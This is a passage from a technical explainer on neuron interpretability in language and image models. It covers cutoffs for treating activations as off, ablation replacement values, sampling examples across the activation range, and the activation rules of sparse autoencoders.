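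The difference grows with the number of neurons. Ten thousand outputs of length 0.01 add up to a vector of length about 1 if their directions are unrelated, and of length 100 if they all point the same way. Outputs can also cancel each other, so removing two neurons together may be harmless even when removing either one alone is harmful.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem when they proposed to define an active neuron by its output size. Earlier work on skipping inactive neurons had counted exact zeros, which limited it to models with ReLU. Their measure is the cumulative error of tail truncation, or CETT. With $n_i(x)=a_i v_i$ as the vector that neuron $i$ adds and $\epsilon$ as the cutoff,

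$$\mathrm{CETT}(x)=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{i\in D}n_i(x)\big\rVert}{\lVert\mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert},\qquad D=\{\,i:\lVert n_i(x)\rVert<\epsilon\,\}$$

The formula adds the small vectors before taking the length, so it accounts for how they reinforce or cancel each other. The three errors listed above are CETT values.

To find a cutoff, they start from the error they are willing to accept:

1. Run the model on about 131,000 tokens from Wikipedia, web pages and other text, and record the output size of every neuron.
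2. Take about 1,000 quantiles of these sizes as candidate cutoffs.
3. Find the largest candidate whose average CETT stays within the accepted error. A binary search does this quickly, by trying the middle candidate and moving up if the error is acceptable and down if it isn't.

Raising the cutoff can sometimes lower the error, although the binary search assumes it never does. For example, if the cutoff already drops five small vectors that point the same way and have a combined length of 0.75, then also dropping a sixth vector, of length 0.5 and pointing the opposite way, reduces the error. Averaging over many thousands of tokens probably hides most such cases.

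Zhang and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-2 7B, which has gated SiLU neurons. Dropping about 70% of the neurons on each token gave an average CETT of 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 1% on a set of standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. They suggest 0.2 as a general limit because smaller models they trained with four different activation functions all began to lose accuracy faster above that error.

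LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 neurons per block, so 70% is about 7,700. The small vectors from these neurons add up to only a fifth of the length of the output, which a histogram of sizes could not have shown. Average output size also increases with depth, so one fixed cutoff is a poor fit for a whole model. A cutoff that suits an early layer would count too many neurons as active in a late one.

CETT measures only the change to one block's output, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A short missing vector could therefore affect the model's final output more than a long one, so the benchmark results are needed in addition to the error of 0.2.

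### Critical sparsity in newer models

Szatkowski and colleagues tested newer models with a simpler procedure. They applied top-p to a vector of internal values, set everything outside the selected group to zero, and used the same $p$ in every layer. They repeated this for a range of $p$ and recorded the share of zeros and the accuracy each time. A model's critical sparsity is the largest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Accuracy is averaged over nine tasks, including common-sense reasoning, science questions and trivia.

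The table gives critical sparsity in percent for some of the pretrained models. The last column shows roughly how many neurons remain active per token, calculated from the first percentage and the width of the block.

| Model | Activation | Gate value | Up value | Block input | Neurons left on per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 | 4,200 |
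| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 9,500 |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. Szatkowski and colleagues stress this trend because it could make large models cheaper to run. It is clear in Gemma 3 but uneven in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model reaches 71.2%, more than the 7B or the 32B. Tolerance also depends on further training. Gemma 3 27B reaches 84.1% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

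The last column is less encouraging for someone who wants to interpret neurons. The share of active neurons falls from half in the smallest Gemma model to about a quarter in the largest, but the blocks become wider, so the number of active neurons rises. With a cutoff that reduces the model's accuracy by 1%, thousands of neurons per block are still active for every token.

Llama 3.1 8B tolerates fewer zeros than the 70% that Zhang and colleagues reported for LLaMA-2 7B. This doesn't show that the newer model uses more of its neurons, because the tasks and the cutoff rules both differ. Top-p uses only the activations, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule also includes the length of each neuron's output vector.

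The choice among relative rules seems to matter little. Szatkowski and colleagues found that top-p and top-k gave nearly the same accuracy at the same sparsity, while max-p did worse in some settings. Applying top-p to the square roots or squares of the values also gave very similar results. This makes sense because all of these rules rank the neurons on a single token in the same order, and differ only in how many they keep on each token.

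The task makes a larger difference. Szatkowski and colleagues found considerable variation between tasks in all three model families. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks where they are more accurate, though not consistently. Szatkowski and colleagues give exact figures per task for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it in steps. Its critical sparsity for activations is 83% on questions about everyday physics and 81% on one programming test, but only 51% on WinoGrande, where the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

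So a cutoff chosen on one kind of text may do more damage on another. Chua and colleagues found that their quantile cutoffs produced close to the intended share of zeros on ten other tasks. The two results are compatible because a cutoff can remove a similar share of values on new text but harm the model's output by a different amount.

### Ranking by the activation or by one of its factors

In every row of the table, the model tolerates more zeros in the activations than in the gate values or the up values, probably because neither factor alone determines the size of the product. A neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 20 has an activation of 2, while one with a gate value of 1.5 and an up value of 0.1 has an activation of 0.15. Ranking by gate value would put the second neuron first, although it contributes far less if their output vectors are equally long.

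Engineers have nevertheless often ranked neurons by one factor, because they want to skip the computation for inactive neurons. As *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out, the activation is available only after the model has computed both weighted sums. By then most of the computation is done. A researcher studying the model runs the full computation anyway and has no reason to accept the poorer ranking.

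Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, tested the exact activation as a criterion in ten models from six families. They kept the 30% of neurons with the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* reports similar figures for its SwiGLU model, where perplexity rose by 0.4% when half of the activations were zero, by 2.5% at 70% and by 7% at 80%. The loss grows slowly at first and then faster, as it did in LLaMA-2.

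A smooth curve like this has no obvious place for a cutoff, and neither does the distribution of the activations. In a layer of Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues plotted, the distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides, roughly like a Laplace distribution, with no gap between "off" and "on" values. If it were exactly Laplace, the 30% of values with the largest magnitudes would account for about two thirds of the total magnitude, and the neurons below the cutoff would account for the rest.

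Their method for saving computation estimates the activations from part of the input, uses the estimates only to choose the neurons, and then computes the chosen ones exactly. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, about 82% of the neurons chosen from the estimates were also chosen from the exact activations. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to neurons close to the cutoff. The full method still loses little accuracy, which suggests that for many neurons near the cutoff, counting them as on or off makes hardly any difference to the model.

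### When the resting value is not zero

So far, "off" has meant close to zero. This makes sense for a neuron that outputs a value near zero when the text contains nothing relevant, but some neurons output a value further from zero in that case.

Chua and colleagues found this in Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, two models with ungated GELU neurons. In Falcon-7B, the most common activation was clearly different from zero, especially in deeper layers. The shape of GELU may be part of the reason. Its minimum is about −0.17, near a pre-activation of −0.75, and the curve is almost flat around that point, so pre-activations between −1 and −0.5 all give activations between −0.15 and −0.17.

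A cutoff around zero picks out the wrong values when a neuron's usual output isn't zero. If a neuron outputs −0.17 on most tokens and 0 on a few, the zeros are the unusual outputs, but a rule based on absolute size counts the neuron as least active on those tokens.

The remedy is to measure from the resting value. If neuron $i$ rests at $r_i$, the block's output is

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=\sum_i (a_i-r_i)\,v_i+\sum_i r_i v_i$$

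The second sum is the same on every token, so one can treat it as a constant and apply the cutoff to $|a_i-r_i|$. Chua and colleagues do this, using the peak of each layer's distribution as the resting value for all its neurons. With a cutoff around zero, they could drop only 12.7% of the activations in MPT-7B before accuracy fell by 1%, compared with 57.4% with a cutoff around the peak. In Falcon-7B, the share rose from 30.5% to 50.3%. Someone who saw only the 12.7% figure could easily have concluded that MPT-7B uses nearly all its neurons all the time.

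They left out this step for gated models because they found that the activations were already centred near zero. That is true of a layer as a whole, but a single neuron can differ. The "again" neuron from OLMo has a negative activation on more than two thirds of all tokens, so it is worth checking a gated neuron's histogram before assuming its activations are centred near zero.

The same question arises when a researcher chooses the replacement value for an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value from the model's point of view, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A popular alternative is the neuron's mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed another, the neuron's most common value, or peak. The three replacements can be quite different. Suppose a neuron outputs −0.15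 on 90% of tokens and 3 on the remaining 10%:

| Ablation | Replacement | Change where the neuron was at −0.15 | Change where it was at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.165 | 0.315 | 2.835 |
| Peak | −0.15 | 0 | 3.15 |

Peak ablation removes only the neuron's response and leaves most tokens alone, so it is a good way to test what the response does. Mean ablation makes the smallest average squared change, but it gives the neuron a value it never has in normal use. Zero ablation removes the response but also slightly shifts the neuron's value on all the remaining tokens. This shift is tiny for one neuron but can add up when thousands are ablated at once.

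*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Ablation deletes information about the input, and the effect of that deletion is what the researcher wants to study. It can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing, because the replacement value may resemble the response to some other text or conflict with the rest of the model's state.

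To reduce it, they look for the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a smaller average difference. Drawing replacements at random can't either, because the expected difference is then an average over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the difference for the best of those values.

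They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the proportions may well differ for single neurons. The best constant is useful for measuring importance, but it depends on the task, which makes it an awkward definition of "off".

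Pochinkov and colleagues tested replacements on individual units in attention modules, not MLP blocks. They chose half of these units at random and fixed each at one value for all inputs. Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Using values from random inputs reduced it to between 18% and 27%. Peak ablation was also best in OPT 1.3B, but in an image model the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. When they ablated 90% of the units in RoBERTa, an older text model, zero gave higher accuracy than the peak.

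Most of these attention units usually have activations near zero, so the three replacements are often nearly the same. The choice probably matters more in GELU blocks like those of MPT-7B. Peak ablation is a sensible default there if the histogram has a single clear peak.

### Negligible for accuracy is not the same as empty

A value may still carry information even if removing it doesn't lower average accuracy, partly because a large loss on one task can have little effect on the average. If a model scores 70% on each of nine tasks, a 1% relative loss of average accuracy could mean that it falls to about 64% on one task and stays the same on the other eight. The removed values would then not be negligible for a study of what the neurons do for that task.

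Accuracy is also a coarse measure. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right answer can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the score. Perplexity reflects this change, but it is an average over tokens, so a neuron that matters only for a rare construction will barely affect it. Using grammar tests, Kong and colleagues found effects of negative pre-activations that their general benchmarks would have understated. A better way to test a cutoff is to compare the model's full predictions with and without the removed values, token by token, and to examine the tokens that change most as well as the mean change.

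A neuron may encode information even if replacing its activations never changes the model's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.05 on French text and 0.03 on English text. A probe could tell the languages apart from this neuron alone, although replacing both values with 0.04 might never alter a prediction. The model may not use the information, or it may get the same information from other neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information a model uses, and they criticised earlier studies for measuring only what neurons encode.

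An ablation test can show that a model performs about equally well when the values below the cutoff are replaced, but the result applies only to the texts, tasks and replacement method tested. Those values may still carry information, so the test cannot show that they are noise.

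## Reading examples across the whole activation range

An ablation test can justify ignoring activations below a cutoff, but it doesn't show what the tokens above the cutoff have in common. Before saying a neuron is on for French, a researcher has to read some of the text on which it is active. Most people start with the ten or twenty passages that give the highest activations. Those activations are far above any useful cutoff, so the passages are weak evidence about tokens that barely pass it.

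### Testing a cutoff against meaning

A better test covers the whole range. Each of its steps can fail in a recognisable way.

1. Record the neuron's activations on text from several different sources. If the text is too uniform, the explanation will describe the collection instead of the neuron, and another collection will lead to another explanation.
2. Divide the range into intervals, treating positive and negative activations separately. Intervals with equal numbers of tokens will nearly all lie close to zero. Intervals of equal width avoid this, but the highest may contain only a few passages, perhaps all from one document.
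3. Draw random examples from each interval, with their surrounding text, and mix in passages chosen without regard to the neuron. If readers find patterns in the unrelated passages almost as often, the other patterns mean little.
4. Write a single explanation for the whole range. A list that grows with every interval ("French, or dates, or the word 'the'") is a sign of failure, and so is an explanation broad enough to fit almost any text.
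5. Score fresh examples from every interval against the explanation, without knowing which interval they came from. Ideally the share that fits stays high down to some value and then drops, and the cutoff belongs there. If the share falls steadily from the top, no value stands out as a cutoff.
6. Plot how often each activation value occurs, multiplied by the value itself. An explanation may fit the highest intervals perfectly and still cover only a small part of this weighted total.

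In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) use the weighted plot because larger activations have larger effects on a model's predictions. The effect is close to proportional in the one-layer model they studied, but they concede that there is no conclusive argument for deeper models.

Suppose a neuron has activations between 0 and 10 on a million tokens, and someone reads the top examples and explains the neuron as "French text".

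| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Share of total activation | Tokens that are French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 990,000 | 0.1 | 75.8% | 0.1% |
| 2–4 | 8,000 | 2.6 | 15.9% | 20% |
| 4–6 | 1,500 | 4.8 | 5.5% | 60% |
| 6–8 | 400 | 6.8 | 2.1% | 90% |
| 8–10 | 100 | 8.7 | 0.7% | 100% |

The explanation is right about every token in the top interval. But if French and other tokens have the same average activation within each interval, French tokens account for only about 9% of the neuron's total activation.

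With a cutoff at 6, 92% of the tokens the neuron is "on" for are French, but it is on for only 12% of all French tokens. With a cutoff at 2, only 30% of the tokens it is on for are French, but it is on for 75% of all French tokens. Bricken and colleagues call these two properties specificity (when the unit is on, the context is usually present) and sensitivity (when the context is present, the unit is usually on). A cutoff that gives high specificity can give low sensitivity, and vice versa.

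Sampling by interval is also a poor way to measure sensitivity. Only one token in a thousand in the lowest interval is French, so a sample of twenty would almost certainly contain none, even though that interval holds a quarter of all French tokens. Measuring sensitivity requires searching for French text directly and looking up the neuron's activations there. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for a few easily defined contexts, such as Arabic script, by scoring how typical each piece of text was of the context.

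### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) is an early demonstration of how top examples can mislead. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The study's "neurons" are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole sentence.

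Bolukbasi and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from the novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident explanation of the neuron, but that explanation would have depended on the collection.

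To find out how common this is, they had two annotators judge whether the sentences in each set of ten shared a pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 entries), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top or random sentences.

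| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

The annotators were not just imagining the patterns, but the patterns changed with the text, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct ones across the four collections. Random directions produced clear patterns as well as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten examples is no evidence that the neuron itself is a meaningful unit.

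Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

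A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these sentences out.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top ten examples. They divided each neuron's activations into five groups of equal size and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single collection, and almost never in all four. They found a trend for between 23% and 30% of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Some directions in BERT therefore seem to have a stable meaning, but they argue that top examples are a poor way to find it. A sentence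 usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the direction.

### Lower activations in image models

Researchers have studied the activation range more systematically in image models, because they have large sets of pictures in which people have labelled every object. A "neuron" in these studies is usually a channel, which has one activation for each position in the image.

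Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues, sets a cutoff for each neuron that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. It then looks for the labelled concept, such as "sky", whose regions overlap most with the positions above that cutoff. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method from single concepts to logical formulas, such as "river OR lake", but kept the cutoff. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco object that this cutoff is arbitrary and so high that it gives only a partial view. With this cutoff, a neuron that is interpretable only at moderate activations would look uninterpretable.

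La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest, and found the best formula of up to three concepts for each cluster. In the lowest cluster, the formula was often something like "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same few labels came up for many different neurons, and also in untrained networks. They concluded that their method produces these default labels when activations are effectively random. Without the untrained networks as a control, someone might have mistaken many of these neurons for colour detectors.

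| Cluster | ResNet18, with ReLU | DenseNet161, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

For each cluster, the table gives the share of 128 randomly chosen neurons that have a default label. In the layer without ReLU, activations can be negative, and the middle cluster contains the values near zero. The most negative activations have specific labels as often as the most positive ones. So only the activations near zero lack a readable meaning, and a researcher who reads only the highest activations of such a neuron misses half of the readable ones.

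In the activation ranges above those with default labels, La Rosa and colleagues found two kinds of neuron. Neuron 455 responds to streets at every level, but to more specific street scenes as the activation rises. Neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its range. Mu and Andreas had looked only at the highest activations and judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues looked at the full range and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. The difference is large, although they made this judgement by hand and call it subjective, and five formulas give an unrelated concept more chances to appear than one formula does.

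In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a separate formula for each activation range. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all images, so the explanation predicts the neuron's activation on any new image. They also divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight equal intervals and plot which kinds of image fall in each.

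In the image model ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Older methods identified the snow but missed the dogs because they use only the top images. The images include dog sleds, so the two roles may be more related than they look. Neuron 140 also changes along its range, but only from one kind of bird to another, so the label "bird" would pass a test on every interval.

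An explanation that covers the whole activation range can still be incomplete. For ResNet-50, the predictions of the better version of Oikarinen and Weng's method had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best older method. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the model's output, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's mean and 1 is perfect. Their method scored only 0.07, and the older ones scored about 0.02 or less.

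### A blinded rating and a sorting test

Bricken and colleagues compared the neurons of a one-layer language model with latents, the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder. One of the model's 512 ReLU neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers had come to distrust their earlier practice of judging units mainly by the examples that activate them most, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in those examples.

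One study divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum and sampled examples from across them. A rater who did not know whether the unit was a neuron or a latent formed one hypothesis about it and scored each sampled interval against that hypothesis. The score reflected the rater's confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens the unit makes more likely.

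The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. The median score was 0 for intervals of neurons and 12 for intervals of latents. A score of 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered units with scores above 8 quite interpretable. The latents fitted their explanations less well at low activations than at high ones.

The gap is very wide, but the study was small. The only rater was one of the paper's authors, who scored 412 intervals, or about two and a half of the 11 available for each unit. Bricken and colleagues partly made up for this with an automated test. The language model Claude wrote an explanation for each unit, then used it to predict activations on new text. Half of the test passages came from across the unit's range. The predictions were again much better for latents than for neurons. Neither test shows that neurons in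 a larger model with many layers would do as badly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, and compared its neurons (split by sign) with transcoder latents. In each trial, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten passages that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B. It then had to decide which of the two units another passage came from. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each setting and chose the passages in two ways:

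- For top sampling, they took the ten passages with the highest activations.
- For quantile sampling, they sorted a unit's recorded passages by activation, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and took one from each.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents with top sampling, but clearly worse with quantile sampling. The units, judge and task were the same in both cases, so the choice of passages caused the difference.

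The test measures whether two units are easy to tell apart, not quite whether each has one meaning. A neuron that responds to recipes, tax law and football could score well if all three appear among its ten passages and the other unit responds to none of them. No human readers checked the results.

### How sampling changes the answer

The invented "French" neuron shows how large the effect of sampling can be. Its activations stay the same in every row below.

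| How the examples are chosen | Share that are French |
|---|---|
| The ten highest activations | 100% |
| At random from all tokens above 4 | 68% |
| Equal numbers from the five intervals of equal width | 54% |
| Equal numbers from ten intervals with equally many tokens | 0.4% |

The last method amounts to sampling tokens at random, and since 99% of them have activations below 2, the neuron looks meaningless. Quantile sampling is useful only after a cutoff has removed the values near zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied such a cutoff by keeping only the units with the largest activations on each token. If they keep 64 of the 20,480 signed units in a layer, each unit is kept on about 0.3% of tokens on average. Their broad sample therefore still covers only high activations, a range about as narrow as the top 0.5% that La Rosa and colleagues criticised in the image studies. Neurons already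 look harder to interpret than latents in that range, and they would probably do worse in a wider one.

The right sample depends on the claim. "When this neuron is above 4, the text is usually French" is a claim about all tokens above 4, so the examples should be a random sample of those tokens. Most will be just above the cutoff, because lower activations are more common, and top examples leave these tokens out. Sampling from equal-width activation intervals is better for finding where the meaning changes. However, an average over the intervals is harder to interpret, because it gives the 100 tokens in the invented neuron's top interval as much weight as the 990,000 in its lowest.

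Neurons' poor scores in the one-layer model are therefore compatible with their good scores on top examples in Gemma. The two studies also differ in the model, the kind of latent and the judge, so sampling may not fully explain the difference in scores. But the Gemma result does not support a low cutoff. Anyone who relies on it to treat neurons as readable units has to set the cutoff high enough that only the tested activations count as "on".

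### Are weak activations noise or other features?

Weak activations that don't fit the explanation may be noise that doesn't affect the model's output, or they may come from another feature that shares the neuron. Neuron 136, for example, seems to respond to dogs as well as snow. Raising the cutoff removes clutter if these activations are noise, but it hides part of what the neuron does if they come from another feature.

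The image studies found that weaker activations affect the output. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one cluster at a time and measured the share of the network's predictions that changed. Masking the highest cluster changed 13.8% of predictions, masking each of the middle three changed between 11.6% and 12.9%, and masking the lowest, where nearly all labels were default ones, changed 9.7%. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on every image. The 100 images with the highest activations, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the half with the lowest activations accounted for more than a fifth.

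These results suggest that activations below the top of the range also affect the model's output, but they don't show that the weak activations carry features. Both studies removed activations, so part of the effect may come from losing the neuron's resting value. Oikarinen and Weng also summed the absolute sizes of the effects, so making the prediction worse on an image counted as much as improving it.

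Even if the weak examples share a topic, such as dogs, the neuron's response to them may not help the model. The response could be interference from a dog feature that the model stores mainly in other neurons.

A test that separates these possibilities must combine reading and ablation on the same examples. The researcher takes only the tokens in a weak activation interval and looks for patterns that are absent from random passages. The researcher then sets the neuron to its resting value on those tokens alone and checks whether prediction error rises or falls.

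| Pattern in the weak examples? | Effect of the replacement on those examples | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Error consistently rises, on predictions related to the pattern | Another feature shares the neuron |
| Yes | No consistent change, or error falls | Interference, or information the model doesn't use here |
| No | Error consistently rises | The neuron does something the reader has not recognised |
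| No | No consistent change | Noise, as far as this text shows |

Interpreting the second and fourth rows requires some caution, because a feature spread over many neurons may remain when one is removed. In that case, replacing the weak values of several neurons that respond to the same pattern is a fairer test.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example of such a shared feature. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to "red". A transcoder latent for "red" combines several neurons. On the tokens where this latent is active, a neuron's activations form a clear cluster, separate from its activations on unrelated text. They also report that neurons' activations more broadly form several coherent clusters, as expected if features share neurons. They call the evidence preliminary, and it again comes from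 activations large enough to pass a cutoff, so it doesn't show whether the thousands of values much closer to zero have a similar structure.

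## How sparse autoencoders produce exact zeros

No cutoff on a single neuron can isolate a feature that a model spreads over several neurons, as Gemma 3 4B seems to do with "red". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the model's activations with a much larger set of latents, most of which are exactly zero on any given token. These zeros are in the SAE rather than the model itself, unlike the zeros in old ReLU networks, and the SAE's designers choose the rule that decides which latents are zero.

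### From a dense vector to a sparse code

The input to an SAE is a vector recorded from the model, such as the activations of one MLP block or the running representation of a token. Suppose the vector has two entries, (0.4, 0.9), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.93, 0.36).

1. The SAE subtracts a learned bias, a kind of average vector. Here the bias is zero.
2. The encoder computes a raw score for each latent, a weighted sum of the entries plus a bias for that latent. If the weights are the same as the directions and the biases are zero, the scores are 0.4, 0.9 and about 0.7.
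3. An activation rule sets some of the scores to exactly zero. A rule that keeps only the largest gives the code (0, 0.9, 0).
4. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, adds up the results and restores the bias from step 1. This gives (0, 0.9).
5. During training, an optimiser compares this vector with the original and adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss.

For an input $x$, a reconstruction $\hat x$ and a code $z$, the loss usually has the form

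$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is 0.16 in the example. The second term penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some activation rules make the penalty unnecessary.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model. The smallest SAE had 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons in the model, and the largest had 131,072.

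### Why the code has to be sparse

When there are more directions than entries in the vector, the set of directions is overcomplete, and many codes rebuild the same vector. In the example, (0.4, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.745, 0.43) both rebuild the vector perfectly, as does any weighted average of the two. The vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether the first latent or the third should be on.

The vector (0.465, 0.18), which is half of the third direction, also has many codes with two or three active latents, but only one with a single active latent. Someone who knows that only one feature was present can therefore identify that feature.

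The same principle, which engineers call compressed sensing, holds for thousands of directions. A long list of numbers can be recovered from a few measurements if nearly all of the numbers are zero. The number that can be non-zero depends on how much the directions overlap. Superposition also relies on few features being present at once, because features that are present together interfere.

Finding the sparsest code is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE's encoder approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful search methods but worried that these might recover features the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP block, so the features it can recover are closer to those the model can access.

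### Five activation rules

The table applies five rules to the same three scores. The last column gives the squared reconstruction error.

| Rule | A latent is on if | Code | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.6 | its score exceeds 0.6, which the rule then subtracts | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.41 |
| JumpReLU, cutoff 0.6 | its score exceeds 0.6 | 0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Gated, gate bias −0.6 | a separate gate is open | 0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.13 |
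| TopK, k = 1 | its score is the largest on this token | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.16 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | its score is among the largest in the batch | depends on the other tokens | 0.13 or 0.16 |

The third latent has the same score in every row, but whether it is on depends on the rule.

Early SAEs used **ReLU** with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes ReLU's weakness. When a feature is absent, its latent's score is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets some false positives through. A more negative bias removes them, but it also lowers the values of features that are present. **JumpReLU** avoids this by giving each latent its own learned cutoff and leaving scores above it unchanged.

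The **gated** encoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses one weighted sum to decide whether a latent is on and another to estimate its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first sum. The two sums use weights with the same direction and differ only in scale and bias, so the encoder is mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU.

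**TopK** applies the top-k rule for neurons to latents and requires no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of active latents, however much there is to represent.

**BatchTopK**, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), relaxes this limit by keeping the $n\times k$ largest scores in a batch of $n$ tokens, wherever they occur. If the batch consists of the example and a second token with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the two largest scores both belong to the example, so its third latent is on. If the second token instead has a score of 0.8, the example's third latent is off. After training, Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence on other text by using one fixed cutoff for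 all latents, the average of the smallest value kept in each batch. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from 1 on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came from the marker at the start of a text, where there is little to represent.

### Shrinkage, and where the cutoff comes from

A calculation for a single latent shows what each penalty does. Suppose the latent's direction is at right angles to all the others, and the input contains this direction with size $m$. With an L1 penalty, the best value $f$ minimises

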